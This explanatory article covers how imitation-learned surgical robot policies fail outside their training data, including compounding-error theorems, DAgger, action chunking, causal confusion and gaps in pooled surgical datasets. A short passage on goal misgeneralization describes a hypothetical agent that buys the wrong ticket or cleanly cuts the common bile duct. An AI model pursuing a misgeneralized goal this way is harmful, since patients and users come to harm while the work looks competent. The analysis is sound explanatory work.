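# Surgical robots trained on pooled demonstrations, and how imitation-learned policies fail outside their training data

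## How a surgical robot learns from recorded demonstrations

Surgical robots hold instruments and move them inside a patient's body. Almost all of those in hospitals only reproduce a surgeon's hand movements. Research groups are now training some robots to act without a surgeon controlling their movements, often by imitation learning, in which a computer program learns from recordings of people operating the robot to produce similar movements in similar situations. The learned rule, called a policy, determines the robot's next movement from its camera and sensor data.

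Recordings cover only some patients, tissues and instruments, so how well a policy copies them does not show how it will handle unrecorded anatomy or a worn instrument. The same is true of AI agents that learned to use a computer from recordings of people's clicks and keystrokes. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward, which exposes it to the results of its own mistakes in a way that plain imitation learning does not.

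### Teleoperation and its by-product

In teleoperated surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles while watching a three-dimensional picture from an endoscope, a camera on a thin rod that enters the body through a small cut. Motors reproduce the hand movements at the instrument tips inside the patient, scaled down and with tremor filtered out. Surgeons used the best-known system, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to company figures cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

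A surgical robot must measure the position of its instruments many times a second in order to move them. These measurements of position and motion are the robot's kinematics. A demonstration is a recording of the kinematics together with the video, so it shows both what the surgeon could see and what the surgeon did. Ordinary keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments produces only video. It is still common, and accounted for three of every four minimally invasive abdominal operations in a sample of US hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019.

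*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of recordings made at Johns Hopkins University with the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the commercial robot. Thirty times a second, the system stored a pair of images from the endoscope, an image from a small camera on each of the two working instruments, and the state of the arms. For each instrument tip, that state includes three coordinates for position and four numbers for orientation, both relative to the endoscope, plus the opening angle of the jaws.

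### From recordings to a policy

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats control as a prediction problem. The recordings supply N pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ), where oᵢ is the observation at one moment and aᵢ is what the demonstrator did next. A neural network with adjustable parameters θ assigns a probability π_θ(a | o) to each possible action a, given the observation o. Training adjusts θ to make this loss as small as possible:

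L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the actions the demonstrator took. Some networks output a single action f_θ(o) instead of probabilities. Their loss is usually the average distance between that output and the demonstrator's action, for instance (1/N) Σᵢ |aᵢ − f_θ(oᵢ)|.

The sum includes only observations in the recordings, so the data do not directly constrain the network's output anywhere else. The formula also has no term for what happens to the patient, so a two-millimetre error on the way back to a resting position adds as much to the sum as one made while the scissors close.

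Yee and colleagues, who trained a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix, found that a policy with low loss can still behave unsafely. They compared versions of the policy that differed in how much of a pretrained image network the training could alter, and ran each version 16 times in a simulator. From the most restricted version to the least restricted, the average error on held-out recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. Even with only 16 runs per version, that increase from one run to eleven is unlikely to be due to chance.

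A policy can also reach low loss by learning a useless pattern. Yee and colleagues left the current jaw opening out of the policy's input because, with it, the policy learned to keep closing the jaw whenever it was already closed. That rule fits most recorded moments but doesn't help the policy decide when to close the jaw.

Many recent policies predict several actions at once, a technique called action chunking. The network outputs a short sequence of actions, the robot executes some or all of it, and the network then predicts a new sequence from new images. In the rabbit policy, a chunk has 16 steps and covers 1.6 seconds of the surgeon's recorded motion. Each step specifies, for both arms, how far the tip moves in three directions, how far the shaft turns and how wide the jaws open, and it also switches the electrosurgery current on or off. The robot executes three steps and then replans.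 Executing more steps before replanning means fewer decisions, so small errors have fewer chances to compound. When Yee and colleagues reduced the number of steps executed before replanning from three to one in the simulator, the share of runs with a port violation rose from 19% to 69%.

The Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023 for inexpensive two-armed robots, popularized action chunking. It is a small network that researchers usually train from scratch on demonstrations of the target task. Its loss sums the absolute error over the whole chunk and adds a penalty on an auxiliary variable that captures differences in style between demonstrations. ACT is a standard baseline in surgical robotics.

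A vision-language-action model (VLA) is much larger and starts from a network already trained on images and text. Further training on robot demonstrations turns that network into a policy, which *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes as connecting visual and linguistic knowledge to robot actions. A VLA takes a written instruction along with the images, so one network can serve many tasks, but it needs far more data than any single surgical laboratory has. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, therefore pooled recordings from more than 50 institutions and used them to train a surgical VLA called GR00T-H.

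### Two tubes, six clips, two cuts

Gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, is a natural test case for such policies because surgeons in the United States perform it more than 750,000 times a year and its steps follow a fairly fixed order. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. The cystic duct connects it to the main bile duct, and the cystic artery supplies it with blood. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to clip both the duct and the artery closed, so that neither bile nor blood leaks, and then cut them.

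The main danger is cutting the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. It runs close to the cystic duct and can look like it, especially in inflamed tissue. To avoid this mistake, surgeons use a check called the critical view of safety. Before placing any clip, they clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver, and free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver. Then they confirm that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. A surgeon who notices a misplaced clip in time can usually remove it, but cannot undo a cut. If the common bile duct is severed, bile leaks into the abdomen or a clip on the stump blocks the liver's drainage, and the patient typically needs reconstructive surgery.

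Hansen and colleagues recorded the clipping and cutting phase on pig gallbladders outside the body (*ex vivo*). A person first dissects the tissue until both tubes are in clear view, so the recorded phase begins after the critical view of safety. One instrument then grasps the neck of the gallbladder. The other places a clip low on the left tube, a second close to the first and a third higher up, then cuts the tube. After each clip and after the cut, it returns to its resting position, where it receives a new clip if it needs one. These eight steps are repeated on the right tube, which brings the total to 17 tasks, including the initial grasp. If each task succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 17 would succeed only about 42% of the time.

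In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a two-level policy on these recordings. The upper network turns images into a short instruction in words, and the lower network turns that instruction into motion. The instruction either names the next task or corrects the current one, as in "move the left gripper closer to me", an example from the project page. The corrections come from recovery demonstrations, in which the operator deliberately puts the instruments in a bad position, such as beside the tissue they should have grasped, and then corrects it.

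### Ways to leave the recorded situations

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those in which it is used. The term covers quite different problems, which are easier to tell apart in a simple software example. Consider an agent that learned to buy train tickets from recordings of people buying them in a web browser.

**Policy-induced shift** comes from the policy's own small errors. Even when the patient and instruments match the recordings, the clip applier may overshoot slightly. The next image then shows a position that no demonstrator produced, and the next action may be worse. Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show this overshoot, followed by a correction from the upper network. The same problem occurs when the ticket agent picks an impossible return date and gets an error message that none of its demonstrators triggered. Recovery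 demonstrations address this kind of shift by adding some of the bad positions to the training data.

**External shift** comes from outside the policy, as when the cystic artery crosses the duct, years of use have loosened an instrument's cables, or the hospital has bought a different camera. Yee and colleagues encountered it in a companion network that identified the current stage of the operation. With the endoscope in the operating room, the network's output matched the surgeon's judgment only about a quarter of the time, so the surgeon set the stage by pressing a key. For the ticket agent, an external shift is a redesigned website. A shift is external if it would still occur were the original demonstrator to repeat the whole operation on the same patient with the same equipment. The crossed artery meets this test, while the overshoot does not and is therefore policy-induced.

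An **undemonstrated task** is a goal for which the training data contain no example. The recordings by Hansen and colleagues end soon after the cut through the second tube. The surgeon's next job is to peel the gallbladder off the liver, and a policy trained only on these recordings has no example of that to copy, even with an ordinary patient. Claiming a refund for a cancelled train is likewise an undemonstrated task for the ticket agent.

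Real failures often mix these causes. Gao and colleagues point out that the task, the environment and the robot's body can all change together, which makes it hard to tell what needs adapting. A missed grasp looks the same whether it comes from an outdated estimate of the object's position, an unsuitable grip or late execution.

In the cases so far, the policy fails because it has no good action to copy. An agent can also act competently but pursue the wrong goal, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization. If the cheapest ticket was at the top of the list in every recording, "buy the cheapest ticket" and "buy the top ticket" predict the same clicks, so the training loss is the same for both. Once the website sorts by departure time, the agent may still use the site quickly and without errors but buy an expensive ticket.

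Surgical tasks can be ambiguous in a similar way. Hansen and colleagues name their tasks by position, "left tube" and "right tube", and note that the left one is typically the cystic duct. A policy that had learned to cut whatever tube is on the left would do little harm if the duct and artery swapped places, because both must be cut. But if the tube on the left were the common bile duct, the same policy could cut it cleanly and accurately, with disastrous results. This hypothetical example shows why smooth motion is poor evidence that a policy has the right target. An unusual layout exposes the error, but more practice in steering the instruments would not correct it.

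### Where surgical autonomy stands

Researchers grade surgical robots by level of autonomy. On the scale used in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a Level 1 robot works under the surgeon's continuous control, a Level 2 robot can carry out preprogrammed actions for a specific task, and a Level 3 robot can also generate a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews. A Level 4 robot has high autonomy, and a Level 5 robot has full autonomy, with no surgeon involved. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four were at Level 2 and the remaining three were at Level 3.

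Autonomy grades depend somewhat on who assigns them. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone for joint replacements at Level 3, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate such milling as Level 4. Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, place most commercial systems at Level 0, meaning no autonomy. The disagreement matters less than it seems because most of the autonomy already in clinical use is not learned. Bone-milling robots and the lasers that reshape the cornea follow a set sequence that a surgeon has approved, and Gumbs and colleagues describe this autonomy as programmed rather than learned.

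Learned policies are still used only in the laboratory. SRT-H completed the clipping and cutting phase on eight pig gallbladders *ex vivo*. Nelson and colleagues tested GR00T-H only on phantoms (artificial models of tissue) and *ex vivo* tissue, and they write that its performance on live tissue, which bleeds and moves, is unknown. In 2026, a policy developed by Yee and colleagues removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, with a surgeon choosing the stage of the operation and ready to take over. A year earlier, policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation had been used in a live animal for simpler assisting tasks, such as holding tissue aside.

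Surgeons remotely steered the humanoid robots in the pig surgeries that ABC News reported in July 2026, as Curl (2026) explains in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, although ABC's headline, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), might suggest autonomous surgery. In September, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) cited a medical review from May that found the more advanced demonstrations of autonomous soft-tissue surgery had been limited to *ex vivo* tissue and animals. No report of an imitation-learned policy operating on a human patient had surfaced by early December 2026.

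## What theory predicts when a policy leaves the demonstrated states

Most mathematical work on imitation learning studies policy-induced shift, so it assumes that the patient, the instruments or the website are the same as in the recordings. Even under this assumption, the predicted effect ranges from almost no loss of performance to errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Much depends on whether the actions are discrete, like keystrokes, or continuous, like the movement of an instrument tip.

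### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

Suppose a task takes T steps, and at each step the policy has a probability e of choosing a different action from the expert. Researchers can estimate e by testing the policy on recordings held back from training, so the estimate applies only to states the expert visited.

In the worst case, the policy never finds its way back after a mistake, so every later step goes wrong too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this case to explain how the cost builds up. The first mistake falls on step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), because the policy must get the previous t − 1 steps right. It then spoils T − t + 1 steps, counting the step itself. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible t gives the expected number of spoiled steps:

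Σₜ e(1 − e)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) = T − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)^T) / e

When eT is small, this is close to eT²/2. The square appears because a longer task offers more chances for a first mistake and also leaves more steps to spoil afterwards. With e = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Steps in the task (T) | Wrong steps if mistakes stay isolated (eT) | Wrong steps if the first mistake spoils the rest | Upper bound (eT²) |
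|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 600 | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |

At ten actions a second, a 60-step task lasts six seconds and a 600-step task lasts a minute. The longer task has ten times as many steps but about 83 times as many wrong ones, which make up a quarter of its steps.

The last column comes from a theorem by Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected cost of a whole run, then

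J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + eT²

The eT² bound holds even if the mistakes are not independent. Suppose the policy and the expert start from the same state. As long as they choose the same actions, they see the same states, so the error rate e on the expert's states still applies. The probability that they choose different actions at any point in T steps is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, eT. A run in which they do can have a total cost at most T higher than the expert's, so the expected extra cost is at most eT times T, or eT². The argument makes no assumption about the policy's behavior after the first difference, because the recordings contain no information about it.

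In real tasks, small errors often do less harm than theory predicts. A clip applier that overshoots by a millimetre, for example, may still be close enough to a recorded position for the policy to correct the error.

Even if errors didn't compound from one task to the next, a policy that succeeded at each of the 17 gallbladder tasks 98% of the time would complete all 17 only about 71% of the time (0.98¹⁷). Completing the whole sequence 95% of the time would require a success rate of about 99.7% on each task. The overall rate would be lower if errors did compound, for example if a crooked first clip made the second harder to place, and higher if the robot could retry failed tasks.

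### Training on the learner's own states

The policy gets lost because its training data come from the expert's states, while its mistakes take it elsewhere. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting data where the policy actually goes. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

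1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. A new policy trains on these labels together with all the earlier data.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for many rounds, and the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

The change in data changes the bound. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that

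J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTe

where e is now the error rate on states the policy itself visits. The proof replaces the expert one step at a time. Compare a run in which the policy acts for t steps before the expert takes over with a run in which it acts for t − 1 steps. The two runs differ only in who chooses the action at step t, in a state the policy reached on its own. The choices differ with the policy's error probability at that step, and a difference costs at most u. Getting from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the policy takes T such replacements, so the total is at most uTe.

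If each mistake takes five steps to correct, mistakes add at most three steps over 600 steps at e = 0.001, compared with 149 in the worst case above. This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the states the policy itself reaches include messy ones where e may be higher.

The gain also depends on u being small. It plausibly is for a misplaced clip, but after a cut through the common bile duct, u is about as large as the cost of failing the entire operation, so the bound guarantees little.

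Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a policy trained only on a human's laps kept falling off the track, and additional laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often ended up pressed against obstacles and hadn't learned how to get out, because the expert was never in that position. The data from DAgger's later rounds included those positions, labeled with the expert's actions.

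In surgery, step 2 would mean letting a partly trained policy move instruments in tissue and make mistakes there. Surgical groups have used recovery demonstrations instead. Developers of language-model agents have adapted DAgger to software.

### A limit that holds for every algorithm

Ross and Bagnell's bound shows what can happen to a policy with error rate e, but it doesn't show that behavior cloning has to produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning learns the task in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example perfectly from a single demonstration.

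Rajaraman and colleagues therefore looked for a limit that applies to every learner. They considered environments with a finite number |S| of states and experts that may use a different rule at each time step. For any learner with n demonstrations, some environment and expert exist for which the expected shortfall is at least of the order of

|S|T²/n

This holds even if the expert never acts at random and the learner can query the expert during n runs, as in DAgger. Behavior cloning's worst-case shortfall is of the same order, so no algorithm can improve on that order. If such a task doubles in length, four times as many demonstrations are needed to keep the total shortfall the same.

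The proof relies on states that the n demonstrations miss. In those states the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where each action leads, so it can only guess. In the proof's environment, a wrong guess increases the loss for the rest of the run. The chance of reaching a missed state is roughly |S|/n per step, which replaces e in eT².

DAgger's better bound is consistent with this result, because mistakes in these environments are so hard to repair that u grows with T. Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps. If the learner knows this exactly and copies a deterministic expert, an algorithm from Rajaraman and colleagues has a shortfall at most on the order of |S|T^(3/2)/n. A surgical equivalent would need a very good simulator of tissue.

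### When discrete actions remove the penalty for length

The quadratic limit applies to experts that can follow a separate rule at every step. Practical policies use one network throughout the task, so what the network learns from step 10 also affects what it does at step 500. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this sharing makes a large difference if training uses the logarithmic loss, −log π_θ(a | o).

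Their main result has three conditions:

- The set Π of policies that the network can represent includes the expert.
- The complexity of that set, log |Π|, doesn't grow with T, which is typical when all steps share parameters.
- The total reward for a run lies between 0 and some number R.

For a deterministic expert and n demonstrations, the policy's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not depend explicitly on T. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, however, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task, which is still much slower than quadratic growth.

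The proof considers entire runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a run. ρ is the same whether the policy or the expert is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The analysis can therefore move from the expert's states to the policy's states without any penalty. Under the logarithmic loss, each demonstration counts as one sample, and ρ falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the demonstrations are.

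This also explains how the result fits with eT². The quadratic growth arises only if errors are fairly common per step and spread thinly across runs, so that a large share of runs contains one. If errors are spread this way, a small ρ forces e to shrink as T grows. If they cluster in a few bad runs, e can be larger, but most runs contain no error.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, cloned it with a network of the same design and varied the length of the task. When they scaled rewards to keep the total constant, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the clone's shortfall. The shortfall did increase with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

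The first condition is guaranteed when the imitator has the expert's own architecture, but not when the expert is a human, who relies on memory, touch and knowledge that the policy's input may lack. Human demonstrators also vary, and for experts that choose at random among actions, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations may have to grow with T² when every step carries its own reward. DAgger also offers no general improvement over cloning in their setting, although they construct special cases in which it does far better, for example when the expert's first move is hard to copy but easy to correct.

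### Why continuous actions are harder

An agent that types or picks from a menu can match its demonstrator exactly, but a policy that outputs instrument positions almost never does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner estimates an unknown smooth curve from n exact points. Its typical error can shrink to about 1/n, but the probability that it gets the value at a new point exactly right is still zero. If any deviation counts as a mistake, the probability of a mistake is e = 1, and the guarantees for discrete actions become useless.

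What matters then is whether small deviations die out or grow. Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this property. Take two runs with states xₜ and x′ₜ and actions uₜ and u′ₜ. For some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1, the runs must satisfy

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρ^(t−k)‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

where k runs from 1 to t. (This ρ is a decay rate, unrelated to the disagreement probability above.) Old differences shrink by a factor of ρ at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues require this both for the system left to itself and for the system under the expert's control, which sounds like an easy case for imitation.

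In one constructed family of imitation-learning problems, a learner can make its error on the expert's states as small as some εₙ, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. When the policy runs for T steps, however, its worst-case error is at least of the order of 1.05^T · εₙ, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 19 for 60 steps and about five trillion for 600, so the bound reaches its ceiling on long tasks.

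The theorem covers every learning algorithm that uses only the demonstrations, including reinforcement learning on recorded data, if the resulting policy is "simple". A simple policy's actions vary smoothly with the current state, don't depend on the past, and include either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm is not given the system's dynamics, because it could use them to consider only policies that keep the system stable.

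The proof uses two systems, A and B, that look identical in the demonstrations. Near the resting point, the state has two coordinates, and the expert data vary only in coordinate 2. The two systems' experts respond to coordinate 2 in the same way and to coordinate 1 in opposite ways, so the difference never appears in the data. A learner that copies the visible behavior still has to choose a response, a, to coordinate 1. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies a small error in that coordinate by 1.2 + a in system A and by −0.95 + a in system B. The two factors differ by 2.15, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1, where the error would shrink. The best compromise, a = −0.125, lets the error grow by 7.5% per step in either system, or by a factor of about 77 over 60 steps.

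Taking no action would have been safe in both systems but would have imitated the expert poorly. By copying the expert's response to coordinate 2, the learner cancels a link between the coordinates that kept system A stable without any action. The initial error arises because the first action depends on a curve that the learner can only approximate.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated such a system. During training, an ordinary cloned policy's loss on held-out data fell while its error in execution rose. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies. Held-out error and safety were similarly mismatched in the rabbit-surgery simulator, though that alone doesn't establish the same cause.

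The result is worse if the system is unstable without control, because the error can then double at every step for any learner that relies on expert demonstrations alone, provided that the system has enough dimensions. This holds even if the learner's policy is random or depends on earlier steps. But plain cloning avoids this growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

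Turning movements into discrete tokens, as some large robot models do, doesn't avoid the problem, because the rounding errors can grow in the same way. Small errors matter less for a software agent, because a click that lands three pixels off usually still hits the button, and the website then responds as it would to a perfect click. For policy-induced shift, theory therefore gives more reason to worry about the surgical controller than about the ticket-buying agent, although these theorems describe worst cases and neither system is necessarily one.

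### Acting in chunks and adding noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) reports that both practices, which are common in robotics, avoid the exponential result under the right conditions. Two of the three researchers who proved the negative theorem also worked on this reply.

**Action chunking** works if the system is stable when left to itself. The robot doesn't react to its small errors while it executes a chunk, so the system's natural stability can shrink them before the policy next observes the state. If the chunks are long enough, the error over the whole run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, regardless of T. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity. The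 robot must execute the whole chunk; the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that predicts sixteen actions and uses only one. The theorem also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in the learner's own implicit model of the system, which may be wrong.

Robots that receive target positions for the instrument tip often meet the stability condition, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each target. In simulated tool-hanging, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. In a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking performed very badly. The rabbit policy's port violations became more frequent when it replanned after every step, which fits the tool-hanging result. But a controller that stabilizes the arm does not stabilize tissue that is stretching, slipping or bleeding, so the guarantee for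 a surgical task is weaker than the arm's stability alone would suggest.

**Noise injection** changes the demonstrations by adding a small random disturbance to each action the expert executes, while recording the action the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small deviations. A policy's errors also enter through its actions, so the disturbances tend to push the system in the directions where errors would grow fastest. In Zhang and colleagues' main theorem, half the recordings are noisy and half are clean, and the policy's error grows at most in proportion to T.

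This method works even on systems that are unstable on their own, as long as the expert keeps them stable. The dynamics, the expert and the learned policy must all be smooth, which excludes abrupt changes such as a jaw closing on tissue or scissors cutting through it. In the running-robot simulation, sufficiently large noise performed about as well as DAgger without requiring the expert to label the policy's mistakes. Recording the disturbed actions as if the expert had intended them ruined the result. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots, and the same concern presumably applies to surgery next to an artery.

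### Where the guarantees stop

All these results assume that the policy runs in the same environment as the demonstrations. External shift breaks that assumption, and tasks that were never demonstrated also change the goal.

In the analysis by Rajaraman and colleagues, states missing from the demonstrations become rarer as demonstrations accumulate. But if a hospital's recordings never include an artery that crosses the duct, because its staff exclude such cases, then another thousand recordings from the same source won't include one either. Suppose that 5% of the patients at a new hospital have such an artery and that the policy fails on half of them. The policy then fails on at least 2.5% of all patients, however low its error rate on ordinary anatomy.

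More fundamentally, the recordings may not determine the right action. A policy that would stop at the crossed artery and one that would cut it can have the same training loss. Which of them training produces depends on the network's design, its earlier training and sometimes the random starting values of its parameters. Training may well produce the policy that stops, and pretraining on images and text is partly meant to make that more likely, but none of the theorems above gives the probability.

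DAgger closes the gap only if the policy runs under the new conditions and an expert labels the states it reaches there. An agent trained on labels from thousands of ticket purchases still hasn't learned how to claim a refund. Chunking and noise have similar limits. They help a policy stay near the expert's path, but an undemonstrated task has no recorded path.

A change in hardware can also undermine stability. As Simchowitz and colleagues' two systems show, a response that steadies one machine can destabilize another, even when the demonstrations look the same. Researchers would need to measure whether a worn surgical instrument ever differs that much from a new one.

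### Copying a cue instead of a cause

A policy can learn the wrong rule through causal confusion, in which it relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard shows a light whenever the driver brakes. A cloned policy that can see the dashboard may learn from the recordings to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that has learned this rule keeps driving towards a pedestrian. With the dashboard covered, the same network has to use the view through the windshield and drives well.

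The recordings contain evidence against the wrong rule, because the light is still off when the driver starts to brake. But such moments are rare, so getting them wrong adds little to the average loss. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) write in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that causally confused agents have low loss on recorded data but perform poorly once they are in control.

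de Haan and colleagues showed the effect by adding the previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and games. The extra information made the cloned policies worse. Some needed many more demonstrations to catch up and others failed completely, and in the game Pong the policy with the extra cue had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points. They also cite a driving experiment by another group, in which a policy that could see the car's past positions predicted the held-out data better but had nearly twice as many collisions on average, about 6.5 against 3.4, though with a wide spread.

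Imitation-learned policies often repeat their previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses this failure, known as the copycat problem. The rabbit policy's tendency to close its jaw because the jaw was already closed is a similar failure.

In these examples, the policy's own behavior breaks the link between cue and action, so more demonstrations or DAgger labels can eventually expose the mistake. External shift can break a link that held in every recording, such as one between "left tube" and "cystic duct". More recordings of the same kind cannot show that such a link is wrong.

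De Haan and colleagues propose experimenting to find out which parts of the input matter. They train one network to act under many different guesses, then either let it act under each guess and compare the rewards, or ask an expert about the states where the guesses lead to the most disagreement. The second method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger. Either method can rule out a false cue only if the test situations separate it from the true one, so a surgical team would have to include unusual anatomy in its tests. Trying out wrong guesses is acceptable on a phantom but not in a patient.

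Larger models have not solved the problem. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a "standing hazard" and list recent cases in which general-purpose robot policies tied their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignored the instruction. They also note that some researchers attribute the problem to feedback-driven distribution shift rather than causal confusion.

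Guo and colleagues study a small network that learns to correct a large, fixed policy from a human operator's interventions. Its training target is the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the small network receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action, and must then learn the whole task from a few interventions. Guo and colleagues prove that more data cannot remove this shortcut, and they avoid it by withholding the input. With two hours of human data, their complete method raised a real robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

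## What the pooled surgical recordings contain and leave out

Theoretical guarantees for imitation learning hold only in the environment the demonstrations come from, so it matters which patients, tissues and robots a surgical policy's recordings cover. The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its coverage, because thousands of demonstrations can come from a few dozen organs.

### From three hours to 780

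For more than a decade, the main public dataset of surgical robot motion was JIGSAWS (the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set, 2014), which holds about three hours of da Vinci recordings. According to Hansen and colleagues, its main purpose was gesture recognition in simplified tabletop settings. Later datasets came closer to surgery. SutureBot covers suturing on a silicone pad, the Expanded CRCD covers practice gallbladder removals, and ImitateCholec, by Hansen and colleagues, covers clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders. Open-H-Embodiment, or Open-H, pools 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions. Nelson and colleagues give these sizes:

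| Dataset | Hours | Episodes | Robot platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS | about 3 | 103 | 1 |
| SutureBot | about 6 | 1,890 | 1 |
| Expanded CRCD | about 7 | 80 | 1 |
| ImitateCholec | about 20 | about 18,000 | 1 |
| Open-H | 780 | 125,815 | 20 |

The 18,000 demonstrations in ImitateCholec last four seconds on average and come from only 34 gallbladders. To collect that many, the operators repeated each task on the same tissue before moving on to the next. They used clips with a disabled latch and stopped short of closing the scissors, so that the tubes stayed intact. Only the last repetition of each cutting task was a real cut, so the dataset has at most 68 real cuts, two per gallbladder. For the other repetitions, Hansen and colleagues later edited the recorded jaw angle so that the scissors appeared to close smoothly and fully.

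Repeated recordings help against policy-induced shift because they show many slightly different approaches to the same tube, and about 5,200 of the recordings are recovery demonstrations. They help much less against external shift because even 540 recordings of one gallbladder all show the same anatomy.

Open-H has far more variety, but its hours are very unevenly distributed:

| Environment | Hours | Share of hours | Datasets |
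|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical procedures on people | 499 | 64% | 11 |
| Phantoms and other benchtop tasks | 119 | 15% | 57 |
| Computer simulation | 84 | 11% | 18 |
| *Ex vivo* tissue | 75 | 10% | 27 |
| *In vivo*, outside clinical procedures | 3 | 0.4% | 6 |

Of the 499 clinical hours, 489 come from the Versius, a robot made by the British company CMR Surgical. The Versius recordings cover four operations: prostate removal (169 hours), hysterectomy (122), hernia repair (119) and gallbladder removal (79). Nearly all the other clinical hours come from six recordings on another company's robot. The Versius recordings have only a single endoscope view, without the stereo images and footage from instrument-mounted cameras that ImitateCholec includes.

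Only 79 of the 172 hours of gallbladder removal recordings come from patients. The rest are about 69 hours of simulation and 23 hours on *ex vivo* tissue. The inventory counts episodes, frames and hours but not patients, so it is unclear how many patients the 79 hours represent. Episodes can't be counted as operations, since the Versius hysterectomy episodes, for example, last about a minute on average.

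A policy can be trained on a different mix of recordings from the one in the full dataset. When Nelson and colleagues trained GR00T-H, they limited Versius recordings to 20% of the training steps, and recordings from Johns Hopkins University made up about 40%.

### Why hospital kinematics are scarce

Surgeons remove most gallbladders without a robot, so most of these operations yield no kinematic data. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) covers 737,908 older Americans who had the operation in hospital between 2010 and 2021, only 3.4% of whom had robotic surgery. The named public collections of gallbladder video listed in *Surg∑* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) are all non-robotic. Some researchers therefore estimate instrument motion from video.

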